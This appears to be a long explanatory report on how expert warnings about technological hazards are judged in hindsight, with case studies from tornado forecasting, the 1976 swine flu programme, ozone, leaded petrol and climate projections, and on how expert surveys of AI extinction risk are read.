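# Expert warnings about technological risk: which have been borne out, and how expert opinion on existential risk is measured

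## What would it mean for an expert warning to be borne out?

Specialists have often warned the public about technology. Physicists building the first atomic bomb worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere, and programmers warned in the late 1990s that computers would fail on the first day of 2000. Some more recent warnings concern technologies that might end humanity, including artificial intelligence (AI). In May 2023, many well-known AI scientists signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

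There are two kinds of research on such warnings. Historians and risk analysts compare old warnings with what happened. Survey researchers and forecasting groups ask experts what they expect and publish figures such as "the median expert gives a 5% chance". Both kinds rely on a few concepts that are harder to define than they seem.

### Warnings and experts

For anyone to check a warning later, it has to specify a hazard, how the hazard would do damage, how severe the damage would be, and when it would happen. In 1969 the journal *Nature* printed a letter about "polywater", a supposed new form of water. The letter's author feared that polywater would grow at the expense of ordinary water until none was left, killing everything on Earth. Other researchers soon showed that polywater did not exist. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, uses the episode as an example of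 a false alarm, and it is an unusually clear one because the letter was so specific. Nobody could show in the same way that a complaint that a technology "may have effects nobody has thought of" was false, so a later historian could hardly score it. Hansson does not think such complaints foolish, and would accept one as a reason not to release a genetically altered earthworm.

Vague language about likelihood does similar damage. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at roughly 30%, but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy apparently took this to mean better than 30%. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) use the example in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* to argue for numerical probabilities. Without a number, nobody can tell afterwards whether the chiefs had warned Kennedy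 or encouraged him.

"Expert" also needs a careful definition, because someone can be a leading expert on a technology and an amateur on its hazards. A chemist who designs a solvent may not know what it does to a liver, as a toxicologist would. The distinction matters for AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe. This could be because reading about the hazard makes people worry, or because worried people do the reading.

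Knowing a subject also doesn't guarantee good forecasts about it. According to Jason Collins's notes on *Expert Political Judgment*, a book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, experts' forecasts were barely better than giving each of three possible outcomes an equal chance, and knowledge of the subject raised experts' confidence more than their accuracy. The forecasts were about politics, so the finding applies only loosely to engineering or toxicology.

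### The two-by-two table

Meteorologists have been scoring warnings for well over a century, and their basic tool is a table with four cells. In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, gives the results:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
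|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) |
| **No warning** | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) |

Finley boasted of his accuracy, and 96.6% of these forecasts were correct. A critic pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have scored 98.2%. Tornadoes struck in only 51 of the 2,803 cases, so a forecast of no tornado was nearly always right. That 1.8% is the *base rate*, meaning how often something has been true in a class of similar past cases.

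Finley's warnings were well worth hearing, even though most were false alarms. When he warned, a tornado followed 28% of the time, about fifteen times the base rate. The same could be true of warnings about technology, so the share that came true is, on its own, weaker evidence of their value than people on either side tend to assume.

The number of false alarms also depends on how readily the forecaster chooses to warn. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, illustrate the trade-off between catching threats and raising false alarms with rough numbers for superforecasters, people selected for high measured accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters could catch half of the real threats while raising the alarm in 16% of the harmless cases. To catch 84% of the threats, they would have to raise it in half of the harmless cases, and to catch 99%, in nine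 out of ten. Ordinary forecasters raise more false alarms at every detection rate, including in 31% of the harmless cases when they catch half of the threats. Skill limits which combinations a forecaster can achieve, but the choice among them depends on values. An expert who thinks a missed disaster is far worse than a wasted precaution will rationally accept many false alarms.

A further difficulty with technology is that nobody keeps a list of the inventions that alarmed no expert and harmed no one. Historians can therefore work out what share of known warnings came true, but not what share of harmless inventions experts warned about. Glahn (2005) observes that the table for modern tornado warnings is incomplete for a similar reason, since nobody knows how many times forecasters rightly issued no warning. Finley could count the days without tornadoes because he forecast for fixed regions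 at fixed times.

### What the table hides

Tornado forecasters learn within hours whether a warning was correct. A warning about a technology may take decades to resolve, and people may act on it in the meantime, so many cases fit none of the four cells.

Suppose that in 1990 a toxicologist warns that a solvent used in print shops will kill 5,000 printers by 2020. The government caps exposure in 1995, and by 2020 the solvent has apparently killed 40. Four historians could look at the same evidence and judge the warning differently. One compares 40 with 5,000 and calls it a false alarm. Another credits the cap for the low death toll and calls the warning a success. A third declines to judge it because the disease can take forty years to appear, so printers exposed in the early 1990s may still fall ill. A fourth notices that many of the dead printers drank heavily and doubts that the solvent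 killed even the 40.

The second historian is claiming *averted harm*: harm that did not occur because somebody acted on the warning. The claim is sometimes right, but it is also a common defense of failed predictions. The warnings about the year 2000 are a large-scale example of this problem. Many older programs stored the year as two digits and could not tell 2000 from 1900. When the date arrived and little broke, critics called the warnings hype. Scientific American reported that officials answered that the United States had spent more than $100 billion on repairs and had averted the problem. A source quoted by Slate described the political difficulty that those who succeed in avoiding a problem "don't have the evidence" that they succeeded.

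What happened to those who didn't act on a warning may provide some evidence of whether it was true. Freakonomics' *Was the Y2K threat real, imagined, or invented?* asks whether every small business and every poor country caught every bug, and if not, what happened to the ones that missed some. This is the right kind of test, though an imperfect one, since the unprepared may have relied less on computers or run software that someone else had already repaired. In the invented case, the test would be a similar neighboring country that never capped the solvent. If 5,000 printers died there, the warning was true. If 40 died there too, the cap did little, and the toxicologist was right that the solvent kills but wrong by a factor of more than a hundred about how many. "Borne out" can therefore mean that the hazard was real or that the harm was as large as predicted. A *true warning*, in the sense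 useful for a historical record, is one whose claimed hazard later evidence confirmed, whether or not the harm occurred.

Disputed evidence is a major obstacle to judging whether a warning was borne out. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), examined 88 cases that earlier writers had cited as needless regulation. In about a third of them, the science was still unsettled, and the earlier writers had mistaken a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety. For mobile phones, for example, most reviews as of 2013 had found no likely hazard from less than ten years of use, but several had too little information about longer use.

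Hansen and Tickner count a case as a *regulatory false positive* only if a government acted against the suspected risk and later science gives at least "high confidence", 67% or more, that the risk was absent. They exclude the claimed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer because no regulator acted on it, though other people would call it a textbook false alarm. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the study for labelling highly uncertain risks "real" where nobody had shown any harm. The dispute is largely about who bears the burden of proof, which strongly affects how many warnings count as false alarms.

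### Warnings that come with a probability

Many modern warnings take the form "there is a 5% chance of disaster". For familiar dangers, such a figure can come from counting past cases. Mellers and colleagues put an American's yearly risk of dying in a flood at 1 in 8 million. A new technology has no accident statistics, so engineers sometimes multiply the probabilities of the failures that would lead to an accident. Hansson shows how easily this misleads. Two safety valves that each fail in one year out of 500 will both fail in one year out of 250,000 if their failures are independent, but one careless maintenance crew can disable both. When neither method works, the number is an expert's degree of belief. Most estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are of this kind.

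A single good outcome does very little to refute a belief like that. Say one expert gives a technology a 5% chance of disaster, another gives it 1%, and no disaster follows. The first expert gave this outcome a 95% chance and the second gave it 99%, so it favours the second by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04 to 1. An onlooker who started with no preference should now favour the second by 51 to 49. The onlooker would need about 73 independent technologies, each with the same pair of forecasts and each harmless, to favour the second by twenty to one. But a single disaster would favour the first expert by five to one. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses two groups of forecasters who disagreed over AI and raises the same puzzle of which group was right if humanity is still here in 2100.

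Forecasting researchers get round this by scoring many forecasts together. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. In the example, the 5% expert scores 0.0025 and the 1% expert 0.0001, a difference too small to mean anything. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, cautions that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without skill. Critics of forecasting tournaments object that for the rarest events "we may have to wait centuries" to learn whose probabilities were any good. Tetlock and colleagues describe this objection and report the reply that anyone who calls a remote danger pressing is already implicitly judging its probability, so it is worth trying to improve such judgements.

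A warning can also be reasonable even if it turns out to be a false alarm. Physicists now know that an atomic bomb could not have ignited the atmosphere. Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), nonetheless counts the first test as a risk, because there was some chance of ignition given what was known at the time, and people can only act on what they know. A historian judging whether the hazard was real would call this a false alarm, but might still commend the physicists for checking.

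### Extinction and catastrophe

A warning of human extinction can never be recorded as borne out, because nobody would be left to record it. Bostrom concluded from this that humanity cannot manage such risks by trial and error. Every past extinction warning available for study is therefore a false alarm, an averted harm or an undecided case, and this would be true whether the danger had been large or small.

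Researchers can still confirm parts of such a warning. An asteroid ten kilometres across probably killed off the dinosaurs, so the mechanism is real, and astronomers have tracked enough large asteroids to estimate a chance of about 1 in 120,000 that one wider than a kilometre will hit Earth in the coming century. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, contrasts this with threats such as AI, for which no such record exists.

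An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction alone makes a poor definition, because humanity will die out eventually whatever it does, at the latest when the universe runs out of usable energy; the catastrophe is dying out early. A *global catastrophe* is an event that kills at least a large stated share of humanity, often 10%. This includes extinction, but also disasters that most people survive.

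Whether an event counts as a global catastrophe depends on the threshold used. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and another of deaths equal to 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, so it meets the first threshold but falls well short of the second. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets a lower threshold for "catastrophic", at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Writers on AI often ignore these distinctions. For example, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms.

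Loose wording of this kind makes comparisons misleading. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. If another survey also put extinction at 6%, comparing that figure with the tournament's 20% for catastrophe would suggest a roughly threefold disagreement, even though the two extinction estimates were the same.

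### Reading a set of answers

In a hypothetical survey, a researcher asks 45 specialists for the percentage chance that some technology will cause a global catastrophe this century. Nine reply, giving answers of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 40 and 85.

The *median* is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, here 2%. The *mean* is the sum divided by the number of answers, here 144 divided by 9, or 16%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the two people who answered 40% and 85%. Without them, the mean would fall below 3%, while the median would move only from 2% to 1%. A journalist could accurately report that the typical specialist sees a 2% chance, that specialists on average see a 16% chance, or that a third of them put it at 10% or more. The median better describes the typical respondent. The mean is useful to someone who has no idea which of the nine to trust, because giving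 each an equal chance of being right leads to an estimate of 16%.

The *response rate* is the share of those invited who answered, here 9 out of 45, or 20%. A low rate doesn't bias the result if the 36 who didn't answer think much as the others do, but the researcher can't tell from the nine replies whether they do. The true median among the 45 would be 0% if all 36 would have answered zero, and 10% if they would all have said 10%.

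Even a survey that every expert answered would measure only how many of them share a warning, not whether the warning is true. A lone toxicologist may be right about a solvent that the rest of the profession thinks safe, and a whole profession may share an unfounded fear. Hansson imagines a panel that puts the chance of a new microbe turning dangerous at 1 in 100 million. He argues that, for the official who receives the report, the chance that the panel has made a mistake may matter more than the figure itself. Counting the experts who agree doesn't show how likely they are to be mistaken, but checking earlier warnings against what followed can give at least a rough idea.

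## How often have warnings about technology proved right?

Researchers have at least twice counted the false alarms in a list of past warnings. Allan Mazur, of Syracuse University, found 13 in a list of 31, or 42%. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner found 4 in a list of 88, or about 5%. Neither list was a random sample, and most of the difference between the percentages comes from which warnings each list included.

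### Public alarms, 1948 to 1971

In the 1970s Edward Lawless and his project team collected more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology had worried part of the American public. Lawless picked 45 for detailed study and published them in 1977 as *Technology and Social Shock*. He meant the 45 to be representative, but he followed no strict rule in choosing them. He left out ordinary transport accidents and industrial fires, and dangers at work such as mine disasters. He also left out matters of government security, except for the death of many sheep near Dugway, an army weapons testing site in Utah.

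In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), Mazur re-examined 31 of these cases, all about health, using some 30 years of further evidence. They include alarms about fluoridated water, birth control pills and nuclear weapons tests. *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004), a notice for a seminar Mazur gave at the research institute Resources for the Future, also mentions asbestos, X-rays, mercury pollution and radioactive waste storage.

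Mazur judged 18 of the warnings true and 13 false. He counted the alarm over thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, as true, and the 1959 alarm over cranberries treated with a suspected carcinogen as false. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, J.W. Anderson's review in *Resources*, the magazine of the book's publisher, reports that judgements on many of the cases had changed since Lawless wrote. That is a good reason to wait decades before judging a warning, and also a reason to treat Mazur's verdicts as provisional.

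Mazur argues that warnings can be judged in hindsight because scientists tend to agree eventually. Almost all now accept that certain refrigerants destroy ozone, for example, while research has not supported the claim that power lines noticeably increase leukaemia. He anticipated that some scholars would object to such judgements. Opponents of a technology predictably rate its risks higher than its supporters do, and experts can disagree in good faith, so a critic might argue that anyone who declares one side right is just taking a political position.

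Mazur then looked at whether features visible from the start separated the true warnings from the false ones, such as who first raised the alarm, what biases its main backers had, and how the press covered it. The clearest difference was in their source. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings were also less likely to be true if the news was already full of other health scares, perhaps because a nervous public, and the reporters who write for it, will accept weaker evidence for the next one.

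With only 31 cases, "more than twice as often" is a fragile result. Suppose scientific institutions produced 16 of the warnings, 13 of them true, and officials and advocates produced 15, 5 of them true. These figures are invented but fit Mazur's totals, and they give rates of 81% and 33%. If Mazur had judged one of the scientists' true warnings false and one of the other group's false warnings true, the rates would have been 75% and 40%, and the first would be less than double the second.

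Mazur's method is also somewhat circular, because he judged whether a warning was true by what scientists later agreed on, and scientists may be readier to confirm a hazard that their own institutions reported. This could matter for a chemical suspected of causing a few extra cancers, though it hardly matters for thalidomide, whose effects anyone could see.

The volume and tone of news coverage were unrelated to whether a warning was true. Warnings that journalists or their sources had worked hard to publicise proved true no more or less often than those that got routine treatment. But every case on Lawless's list had received enough coverage to worry people, so Mazur could compare heavily covered warnings with moderately covered ones, but not with warnings the press ignored.

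The pesticide DDT fits Mazur's pattern badly. Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* (1962) warned that DDT harmed wildlife and might cause cancer in people. Carson had some scientific training, but Mazur points out that she wrote as a journalist and citizen, not as a researcher at an institution. Her warning wasn't isolated either, since her readers remembered the cranberry scare and thalidomide. Someone applying Mazur's two hallmarks in 1962 would therefore have discounted her warning, which in Anderson's view arguably did the most to create the modern environmental movement. Hansen and Tickner later classed DDT as a real risk.

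### Eighty-eight alleged overreactions

*Late lessons from early warnings*, published by the European Environment Agency in 2001, collects case studies in which somebody gave an early warning and nobody took preventive action. Because the editors chose warnings they already knew to be true, the collection can show how officials come to ignore good warnings, but not how often warnings are good. The editors also asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable.

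The agency's second volume, published in 2013, included a chapter by Hansen and Tickner that tried to fill this gap. It drew on a journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The chapter challenged a common argument against the *precautionary principle*, the idea that authorities should sometimes act on a suspected hazard before the evidence is conclusive. Critics say that governments following the principle will waste effort on dangers that don't exist.

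Hansen and Tickner collected their 88 cases by searching the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and by interviewing experts. They then checked each case against the science, starting with reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then those by national agencies, and using individual studies only where they found no such review. If the reviews conflicted, they usually rejected the allegation, unless most scientists in the field accepted an explanation for the conflict.

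Each case then had to meet both parts of the definition, which required government action and, later, "high confidence" that the risk was absent. Bans, labels and other restrictions counted as action, but a decision to do more research didn't, and neither did a company withdrawing its own product. The threshold for high confidence was 67%, taken from a scale devised for the UN's climate panel. If scientists were 60% confident that a chemical was harmless, its case would remain unsettled.

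Only four cases passed. The full list of verdicts breaks down as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Passive smoking and lung cancer |
| Evidence unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered too few of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
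| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The label "real risk" covers hazards of very different sizes. Critics had called acid rain a false alarm for American forests. In 1996 a US government research programme reported that most forest ecosystems were not known to be suffering, but that acid rain had damaged some sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the east. Hansen and Tickner counted this as a real risk, and the warning was true in the sense this report uses, but a prediction that forests would die across the country would have been badly wrong.

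The 11 unregulated alarms include some that most people would call false. In 1998 a study of 12 children, published in *The Lancet*, suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism. Large studies found no such link, and ten of the original authors withdrew their support for the finding. British vaccination rates fell for a time, but health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so no regulator had made a mistake and the case doesn't count. It is also a clear exception to Mazur's first hallmark, since medical researchers raised the alarm in a respected journal.

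The verdict on nuclear power is harder to defend. Some critics argued that fear of accidents unjustifiably stopped American reactor construction. Hansen and Tickner reply that accidents are a serious possibility, that radioactive waste is also a hazard, and that nuclear electricity was expensive. High costs may well explain why utilities stopped ordering reactors, but they are irrelevant to whether the warnings about accidents were true.

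Nitrites, which are used as preservatives, can form carcinogens in the body, but they also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning. American regulators decided against a ban and in 1978 required bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Hansen and Tickner thought the regulators had handled two real risks sensibly, although critics had listed nitrites among the great unfounded scares.

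The four accepted false positives have little in common. In 1977 the US government required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that it did so through a mechanism that doesn't operate in people. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and they gave no new approvals for years. A World Health Organization review in 1981 found food irradiated at moderate doses safe to eat. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease, to return and destroy much of the harvest. The blight returned but did far less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather. The fourth case is the best documented.

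### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976 respiratory disease spread through Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Most of the sick had an ordinary strain of influenza, but some had a new one that resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) describes 13 patients with the new strain, one of whom died. Blood tests suggested that it had infected up to about 230 recruits, and three laboratories independently identified the virus within 15 days of the first samples being collected. Together, these findings left no doubt that the virus existed and could pass between people.

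Experts had several reasons to fear a pandemic. Flu epidemics had struck the United States in 1946, 1957 and 1968, which suggested an eleven-year cycle. Under another theory, virulent strains returned after sixty or seventy years, and almost sixty had passed since 1918. New strains had also tended to appear at low levels late in one flu season and spread widely in the next. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne warned of an imminent pandemic in the *New York Times* that February. He later wrote in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* that he had opposed keeping the vaccine in storage while waiting for more cases.

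Only one member of the government's vaccine committee favoured storing the vaccine. In March President Gerald Ford called in leading scientists, who voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. Some of them felt that Ford had already made up his mind. Before the vaccinations began, British researchers had deliberately infected six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. This was evidence against a pandemic. According to Hansen and Tickner, the programme's scientists knew of the result.

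The pandemic never came. Gaydos and his co-authors found that nobody had ever isolated the virus outside Fort Dix, and that it had apparently vanished from the base by the end of February, before Ford made his decision. The government still vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), though other accounts give 40 or 43 million. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease.

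By then the authorities had received reports of 107 cases of the syndrome and six deaths. Hansen and Tickner put the rate at one case per 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with less than one per million among the unvaccinated. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a later review, gives about one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, which would mean about 450 among 45 million people.

The federal government spent over $100 million on the programme, and states and cities spent about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and settlements and legal costs probably added another $100 million. The total of about $225 million is roughly 6% of the $3.9 billion that the 1968 pandemic cost the country. Counting only money, a vaccine that completely prevented another pandemic of that size was worth buying if the chance of one was above 6%, or above 12% if the vaccine prevented only half the damage.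 This calculation leaves out the people the vaccine harmed and the 33,000 Americans who died in the 1968 pandemic.

Sencer and Millar still defended the decision thirty years later, arguing that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. David Sencer had a personal stake in the question, since he had directed the Center for Disease Control in 1976, recommended the programme, and lost his job after it collapsed. But Hansen and Tickner, who had no such stake, also thought it far from obvious that the decision was wrong given what scientists knew at the time. The stronger criticism is that Ford committed to vaccinating people as well as producing the vaccine. Officials could have stored the vaccine and waited for a single case outside the base before using it, though the disease might then have spread faster than they could distribute the vaccine.

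### Why 42% and 5% can both be right

Mazur asked what share of well-known alarms were false, while Hansen and Tickner asked what share of complaints about over-regulation were correct. The two shares could differ widely even if everybody agreed about every hazard.

Suppose 420 of 1,000 public alarms are false. Governments act on 100 of the false alarms, and in 20 of those cases later research finds with high confidence that the suspected hazard is harmless. Critics of regulation then publish a list of 400 supposed overreactions, which includes those 20 along with many real or unsettled risks. A researcher using Mazur's method would find that 42% of the alarms were false, while one using Hansen and Tickner's would agree that 20 of the 400 listed cases, or 5%, were overreactions.

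The share of false positives also depends on which categories in the real list are counted. Counting only the 28 real risks and the 4 false positives raises it from 5% to 12.5%. Adding the 11 unregulated alarms, and assuming all of them were false, gives 15 out of 43, or 35%, which is not far from Mazur's figure. That assumption overstates the number of false alarms, since one of the 11 was about asbestos in hair dryers, and asbestos is dangerous.

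The 32 unsettled cases could raise the share of false positives even further. If all of them eventually proved to be false alarms, and governments had acted in each, regulatory false positives would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list. The 5% figure is therefore close to a minimum, because it counts only the mistakes that research had revealed by the time the paper was written.

### How much weight the counts can bear

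Critics of regulation supplied most of the 88 cases. Two books, *Facts Versus Fears* by Lieberman and Kwon and *Junk Science Judo* by Steven Milloy, account for 43 of them in Hansen and Tickner's table. The critics' lists also included global warming, damage to the ozone layer, and lung cancer from passive smoking. Each weak complaint lowers the percentage of false positives, however well or badly governments regulate. Finding only 4 false positives in 88 cases is good evidence that these critics were careless. To learn how often precaution is a mistake, researchers would have to start from a list of precautionary regulations.

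Hansen and Tickner nonetheless conclude that fear of false positives is "misplaced", and that false positives are rare compared with neglected true warnings. Their evidence doesn't support a claim that broad. The agency's first volume contained only neglected true warnings because its editors had looked for them, so the two collections can't show which mistake is more common. The chapter also appeared in a series meant to draw lessons for precautionary policy, and its rules supported precaution by normally keeping a case off the list of false positives if scientific panels disagreed about it.

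Cox gives examples of risks that he thinks the 2007 article called "real" too easily. In some cases, the article treated safety limits that regulators had deliberately set on the cautious side as measurements of the danger. In another, it assumed that children had eaten contaminated soil, and took this as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified. It also treated some ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. If Cox is right, some of the 28 real risks belong among the unsettled cases, or even among the false positives. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but think their main finding would still hold.

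The two studies sometimes reach different verdicts on the same case. Mazur called the cranberry alarm false, but Hansen and Tickner called it unsettled. They also left electromagnetic fields unsettled, although Mazur used power lines and leukaemia as an example of a claim that research had failed to support. They attributed seven of their 88 alleged false alarms to Mazur's book and accepted none of the seven as false. They classed two of these, mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate, as real risks. If Mazur counted both as false, accepting their verdict would raise his share of true warnings from 18 in 31 (58%) to 20 in 31 (65%).

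Mazur's percentage is also uncertain because it rests on only 31 cases. Even if Lawless had drawn them at random from all public alarms, the 95% margin of error would put the true share of correct alarms between about 41% and 74%. One can safely conclude only that a large fraction of the prominent health alarms of those decades were right and a large fraction were wrong.

New evidence could still change the classification of many of the cases. Hansen and Tickner's evidence on mobile phones stops around 2011. By then, most of the studies in a large international project had found no link with brain cancer, but a few small ones had found slightly more tumours among people who had used phones for ten years or longer. Better data on these long-term users would help settle whether the warning was true. But even conclusive proof that phones are safe would not add a fifth regulatory false positive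 unless a government had also restricted them.

Neither list includes warnings that everyone has forgotten. Lawless used only cases that had been in the news, and Hansen and Tickner used only cases that someone had complained about in print. Both lists would miss a chemist's forgotten letter wrongly warning about a harmless solvent, as well as a sound warning that a manufacturer acted on before any reporter heard of it. Including forgotten false alarms would lower the share of warnings that proved true, while including forgotten sound warnings would raise it. A search for these missing cases could start with the 150 or more episodes that Lawless's team collected but never studied in detail, though those had all been in the news too.

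## What separated the warnings that held up from those that did not?

Six famous warnings have histories detailed enough to compare, though counting past cases can't show whether a new warning is true. Later evidence bore out the warnings about the ozone layer, leaded petrol and global warming. The warnings about recombinant DNA, the year 2000 computer bug and mass famine either did not hold up or are hard to judge.

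### Ozone

Chemists working for General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the late 1920s as a safer replacement for poisonous or flammable refrigerants, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans. In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock reported finding a CFC in the air all along the Atlantic and said it posed "no conceivable hazard".

Two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, wondered where the gases ended up. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroyed them, so they would last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. In June 1974 the two described in *Nature* what the chlorine would then do to ozone, the gas that shields the ground from most of the sun's ultraviolet light:

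Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can react again and destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* says that nobody before 1974 had thought such damage possible. It argues that regulators could still have been wary of CFCs, because they were artificial, long-lived and certain to spread everywhere. A rule based on those traits would presumably catch some harmless chemicals too.

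DuPont, the largest producer, called the theory unproven and promised to stop making CFCs if good evidence of harm appeared. Other laboratories soon measured the key reactions, and balloon measurements showed CFCs thinning out at the heights where ultraviolet light should destroy them. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. But nobody could settle how large the damage would be. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979, and only 2% to 4% in 1984. A reader of the 1984 report might reasonably have concluded that the problem was minor.

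In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this, because the models left out the icy clouds of the polar winter, on which inactive chlorine compounds turn into destructive ones. The European Environment Agency notes that the discovery was largely luck, since it came from research done for another purpose. Rowland and Molina had correctly identified the cause, but the damage came sooner than expected and in a place nobody had singled out.

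In September 1987, thirteen years after the warning, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments turned this into a near-total ban. Ozone over Antarctica should return to its 1980 level in the 2060s.

### Leaded petrol

Thomas Midgley, who led the work on CFCs, had already invented leaded petrol. In 1921 he found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and the fuel went on sale in 1923. Physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who studied toxic gases, and Alice Hamilton, the leading American authority on industrial poisons, warned that exhaust fumes would endanger the public. Henderson predicted in 1925 that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the government noticed.

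Critics of leaded gasoline had some evidence of harm. In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to tetraethyl lead, several of them after becoming delirious. The deaths showed that the concentrated chemical was dangerous to workers, but left open whether diluted exhaust would harm pedestrians. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General examined 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers, and reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It also cautioned that longer exposure might give a different result and urged the government to keep studying the matter, but the government left the research to industry.

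For the next forty years most of that research came from Robert Kehoe, a physician whose laboratory depended on money from the companies that made and sold the additive. Kehoe argued that lead occurs naturally in the body, that people excrete it about as fast as they absorb it, and that it is harmless below a threshold of 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. (American health authorities now treat 3.5 as high for a child.) He also held that critics had to prove harm before anyone restricted the fuel. To show that lead was natural, he tested Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic and found lead in them, but they were eating from lead-glazed pottery.

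Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had used lead isotopes to calculate the age of the Earth, made the measurements that undid Kehoe's argument. Stray lead kept contaminating his samples, so he built an ultra-clean laboratory and began to ask where the lead came from. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as was natural. Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and thought Patterson woefully ignorant of biology, but recommended publishing it so that others could refute it. Patterson and two colleagues then found that lead in Greenland's snow had risen most steeply after 1940. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their baby teeth did worse on intelligence tests.

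Between 1976 and 1980 American refiners cut their use of lead by about half, and the average blood lead level fell by 37%, which is strong evidence that much of the lead in people's blood had come from petrol. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 98 years after the first sale. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) lists leaded petrol among the "widely accepted tragedies".

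### Global warming

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that carbon dioxide could warm the planet, and in 1958 Charles Keeling began the measurements in Hawaii that showed the gas building up. Several scientists published temperature projections in the 1970s, when the world seemed to have been cooling for decades. Some of their colleagues expected further cooling. In 1971 S. I. Rasool and Stephen Schneider argued that carbon dioxide would have little effect and that dust and smoke might bring on an ice age.

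*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001, including Rasool and Schneider's, with observed temperatures. Each comparison ran from the projection's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. A projection passed if measurement error and natural variability could explain the gap between the projected and observed warming trends. Ten passed, four showed too much warming and three showed too little.

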